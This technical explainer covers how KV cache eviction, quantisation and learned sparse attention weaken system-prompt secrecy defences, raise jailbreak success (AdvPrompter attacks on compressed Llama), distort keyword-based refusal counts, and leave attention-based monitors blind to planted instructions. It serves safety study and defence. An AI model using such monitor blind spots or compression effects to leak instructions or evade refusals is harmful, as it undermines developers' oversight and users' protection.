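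Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five rules for choosing what to keep. They also recorded which part of a prompt each rule tended to favour:

| Rule | Positions it keeps | Instructions it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent | Later ones |
| H2O | Those that later tokens attended to most, on average | Later ones |
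| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most | Later ones |
| TOVA | Those that the last token attends to most | Orders not to disclose something |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors | Earlier ones, slightly |

None of these rules can account for a request that hasn't arrived yet. If the server compresses a system prompt in advance, an instruction to keep the prompt secret may have received little attention, because nobody has asked to see the prompt yet.

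### Instructions that fade unevenly

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as to answer in a particular language. As the server evicted more entries, the models began to ignore some kinds of instruction but still followed others. With StreamingLLM, for example, Llama 3 almost always followed language instructions at low compression, but its compliance fell quickly as compression increased.

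They then wrote system prompts that combined an order not to disclose the instructions (the defence) with one of the IFEval tasks (the directive). They compressed only the system prompt and asked the model to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage as the share of the directive that reappeared, in order, in the reply.

When the defence came first, the models still followed the directive well at high compression, but they leaked it much more often. At the highest compression, leakage fell again because the models no longer had the text to leak. When the directive came first, the models stopped following it at much lower compression.

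The main cause was eviction bias, where a rule removes a larger share of one instruction than of another. Suppose a defence of 80 tokens comes before a directive of 120, and the cache has room for 100. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96, which leaves 4 of the 80 defence tokens and 96 of the 120 directive tokens.

Chen and colleagues propose fair eviction, which keeps the same share of each instruction:

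tokens kept from X / length of X = tokens kept from Y / length of Y

The fair version of StreamingLLM keeps the same first 4 tokens and divides the other 96 places between the defence and the directive in proportion to how many tokens each has left. In the example, it keeps 41 tokens of the defence and 59 of the directive.

Equal shares aren't enough if the rule keeps the wrong words. K-Norm was already close to fair, yet models using it leaked a lot. The researchers therefore also tried whitelisting, which protects chosen words from eviction. They protected the order not to disclose anything and the sentence the model should reply with instead.

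Each remedy's score is the average of its gain in directive accuracy and its reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40 to 70 percent of entries evicted, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama 3 and 0.18 on Qwen. It improved the other four eviction rules by less than 0.05, and its gain for H2O on Llama 3 was indistinguishable from zero. Whitelisting helped StreamingLLM about as much as fair eviction did, and it also improved the other four rules on Qwen by 0.07 to 0.12.

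A developer can apply either remedy to a system prompt written in advance. Both are harder to apply in a long agent session, where someone would have to mark the important instructions as they arrive. In a further test with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model leaked its instructions even with nothing evicted from the cache, so eviction isn't the only cause of leaks.

After a leak of this kind, an attention map of the reply would accurately show that the model didn't read the defence, but not whether the model ignored it or no longer had access to it. An investigator who reran the conversation with a full cache might not reproduce the leak. A log of evicted positions would show whether the model still had access to the defence. At one bit per head and position, a log of a single round of eviction takes only 3.4 MB for Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens.

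### Refusals after eviction

Safety training can also become less effective. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with FastKV, a method that processes every token up to a chosen layer and passes only some of them to the remaining layers. They attacked the model with AdvPrompter, which trains one language model to write prompts that get past another's refusals.

With a quarter of the tokens kept, the average success rate over ten random seeds rose from 0.440 to 0.506 when Llama wrote the attacks itself. When a Mistral model wrote them, it rose from 0.299 to 0.632. Ni and Lao suggest that the persuasive wording around a harmful request attracts attention and pushes the harmful words out of the cache. The later layers then have too little evidence to trigger a refusal. (Cache quantisation, which lowers the precision of the stored numbers but removes no links, can also reduce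 refusals, as Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*.)

Their remedy, AnchorKV, starts from a direction in the keys of layer 15. This is the difference between the average key on 312 harmful prompts and the average key on harmless prompts with similar wording, such as a request to patch a security flaw instead of exploiting it. The direction separated 208 new prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. AnchorKV then lowers each token's chance of being kept according to how harmful its key looks:

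score = a − λ × ā × h

Here a is the token's importance under FastKV, ā is the average importance, and h is how far the token's key exceeds a threshold along the harm direction, or zero if it doesn't. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the most important 30 percent are exempt from it.

The table shows the results for several penalties, along with the average score on LongBench, a set of ordinary long-text tasks. Without compression, the LongBench score was 49.23.

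| Penalty λ | Attack success | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

A moderate penalty greatly reduced successful attacks with little downside, but a very strong one made them more common than they were with no penalty. Ni and Lao think the strong penalty evicts ordinary content that the model needs to understand the prompt. All the attack results in the table come from a single random seed, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

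The remedy also seems at odds with the explanation for the problem, because AnchorKV makes harmful-looking words more likely to be evicted, although losing such words is supposed to be why the model complies. The way Ni and Lao count successful attacks may partly explain this. They treat any reply without a phrase such as "I apologize" as a success, and they observe that compressed models sometimes give stock safety phrases unrelated to the request. Such replies would lower the measured success rate even if the model hadn't recognised the harm.

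### Refusals that keyword counts miss

The opposite error is also possible, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much these soft refusals distort the results. They tested Qwen2.5 3B on 200 harmful requests, each placed after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The model answered every request twice, once with the full cache and once with only the first four positions and the last 30 percent.

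| Measure | Full cache | After eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by keywords | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals found by a trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals found by a second language model | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The share of requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 2 to 19.5 percent when counted by keywords alone, but fell from 1 to 0.5 percent according to the classifier.

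A human annotator read the 56 replies on which the keywords and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. In 51 of those 53, the model had refused in words that weren't on the keyword list. A second annotator checked 30 of the replies and agreed with the first on 28. The apparent loss of safety in this experiment was therefore almost entirely a measurement error.

The error depended heavily on the conditions. The next table shows how many percentage points refusals fell after eviction, and a negative number means that they rose:

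| Setting | Keywords | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| No filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 512 tokens of filler | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| No system prompt | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| SnapKV in place of the simple rule | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with 4-bit weights | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Requests from the official HarmBench set | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The change in wording also happened without a system prompt, so losing the prompt's safety instructions can't explain it. Protecting the first 64 positions instead of 4 raised keyword refusals from 80.5 to 87.5 percent, and protecting 128 didn't raise them further. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that early tokens in general influence how a model phrases a refusal.

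The last row suggests that not every fall in refusals is a measurement error. On the official HarmBench requests, the classifier also found that refusals fell from 97.0 percent to 92.5 percent, a net loss of nine in 200. The drop is small but statistically significant.

These results cast doubt on the attack rates in the AnchorKV experiments but do not refute them. The simple rule keeps the end of the prompt, so the harmful request always stayed in the cache. The AnchorKV experiments used FastKV, which chooses tokens by attention and could have evicted part of the request, and AdvPrompter attacks, which were written to avoid refusal. Scoring the saved AnchorKV replies with a classifier would show how much of the increase was real. A developer who monitors refusals by keyword should recheck the monitor after any change to the cache, using prompts as long as those in real use.

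### Models trained to read selectively

Eviction imposes missing links on a model that learned to work with all of them. Some newer models learn from the start, or in later training, to read only a selection of the earlier text. The best-known design is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In each layer that uses it, the model does the following for every new token:

1. A small scoring network, the indexer, gives every earlier position a score. The indexer has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the attention heads.
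2. The model selects the positions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number such as 2,048.
3. All the heads in the layer compute ordinary attention over the selected positions only.
4. For the next token, the indexer scores all the positions again, so a position skipped once can be selected later.

The fourth step is the main difference from eviction. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanSparse* that the system has to keep the whole history because it can't predict which entries a later token will select.

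The indexer's score for position s is

score = sum over j of w_j × max(0, q_j · k_s)

where the q_j are the indexer's queries, w_j is the weight given to each, and k_s is its key for position s. Developers first freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to imitate the heads' attention weights, added up over all heads. They then train the indexer and the model together.

Because the indexer learns from this sum, a link that matters to one head competes with all the other heads' links. If one head in a 32-head layer gives a trigger phrase a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it none, the average weight is 0.028. A perfect selector would keep the phrase, because at most 2,048 positions can have an average weight of 1/2,048 (about 0.0005) or more. If the one head gives the phrase only 0.01, the average is 0.0003, and even a perfect selector might skip it.

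Real selectors don't always pick the positions with the most attention weight. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, describe a selector built at the Chinese company Meituan. It always selects the first 16 positions and the latest 1,024, and the indexer chooses the rest. The researchers compared its selection with the 2,048 positions that would have received the most weight under full attention. In the four layers they examined, only 56 to 66 percent of the positions matched on average, but the selected positions held 95 to 98 percent of the full attention weight, so most of the mismatches involved weak links.

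Those figures come from a single text of about 6,000 tokens, in which the model could select a third of all positions. At 100,000 tokens, it could select only 2 percent. The figures also overstate coverage of distant text. In another test, the first few positions and the recent window together held about 83 percent of the attention. If the same was true here, the missing 2 to 5 percent amounts to 12 to 29 percent of the attention paid to all other positions, where an old email or web page would be.

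The models still perform well. On a set of long-text tasks, the smaller LongCat model scored 59.0 with selective attention and 58.5 with full attention. Zan and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and long texts, but not refusal or deception.

### Which current models use it

Several large open-weight models use the learned selector. Zan and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, and their own version is part of LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

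*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a hybrid that alternates two kinds of layer, both of which merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, they work like this:

| Layer type | Tokens per merged entry | Entries read at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sparse attention | 4 | Up to 512 of 25,000 |
| Heavily compressed attention | 128 | All 781 |

Both kinds of layer also attend to each token in a recent window. The merged entries resemble the proxies that other methods use for weak links, except that the model learns during training how to form and use them.

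DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and the new model's cache needs a quarter of the GPU memory, according to DeepSeek (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a revised form of compressed sparse attention that reuses selections across layers and searches for entries in stages. If several layers share a selection, none of them can use an entry that the indexer misses.

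### What a monitor can read in these models

If a layer never selected a position, none of its heads read from it, so there is no link to record and a complete record of the layer is sparse. In V4-Flash at 100,000 tokens, each head in a compressed sparse layer has about 51 million weights outside the recent window. At two bytes each, these weights take up about 102 MB, compared with 20 GB for a full map, and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the text. All the heads in a layer share one list of selected entries, which takes up about another 205 MB.

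This record shows everything the heads read, but not why the indexer left out the rest. In the harm-pressure study, a head put little weight on the right answer, but that weight was still visible in the full map. An indexer could learn to leave the answer out, and it would then have no weight at all. A supervisor could recompute the indexer's scores, because the system keeps the indexer's keys for the whole text, but the result may not match the original selection. To save GPU memory, the system that Pan and colleagues built first searches a compressed copy of these keys and computes exact scores only for the promising ones. Logging the selection as the model runs is safer.

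Merged entries limit how precisely anyone can trace a source. In a compressed sparse layer of V4-Flash, each entry mixes information from eight neighbouring tokens, since consecutive entries overlap. A link to such an entry can't by itself show which of those tokens the model used. A link in a heavily compressed layer identifies only a paragraph-sized block.

*DeepSeek-V4* also gives each head a built-in attention sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that doesn't belong to any position. The recorded weights in a row can therefore sum to much less than 1. Suppose they sum to 0.25, of which 0.04 goes to a web page. A monitor with a 5 percent threshold would miss the page, even though it received 16 percent of the attention that went to actual text. Sink detectors such as SinkProbe may also have less signal to use, as in the retrained GPT-2.

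A monitor calibrated on full attention can also raise false alarms. Suppose a web page would get 4.8 percent of a head's attention in a full map, and the model selects every link to the page but skips others that hold 5 percent of the weight. The softmax spreads that weight over the selected links, so the page's share rises to 0.048/0.95, or about 5.05 percent. That is enough to trigger the alarm, even though the head's raw scores for the page haven't changed.

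In hybrid models, most layers may lack attention maps, as they did when Attention Tracker was used on Qwen3.6. DeepSeek-V4 has no layer with a token-by-token map of the whole text. If a planted instruction influences the model through a layer without a usable map, a supervisor may have to trace that influence through activations.

Developers can correct for much of the shift in attention weights by choosing heads and setting thresholds on the deployed model, with the same selection and cache settings that users get. They need to repeat this when the serving software changes, because a faster search or a smaller cache can change which links exist even if the model's weights don't.
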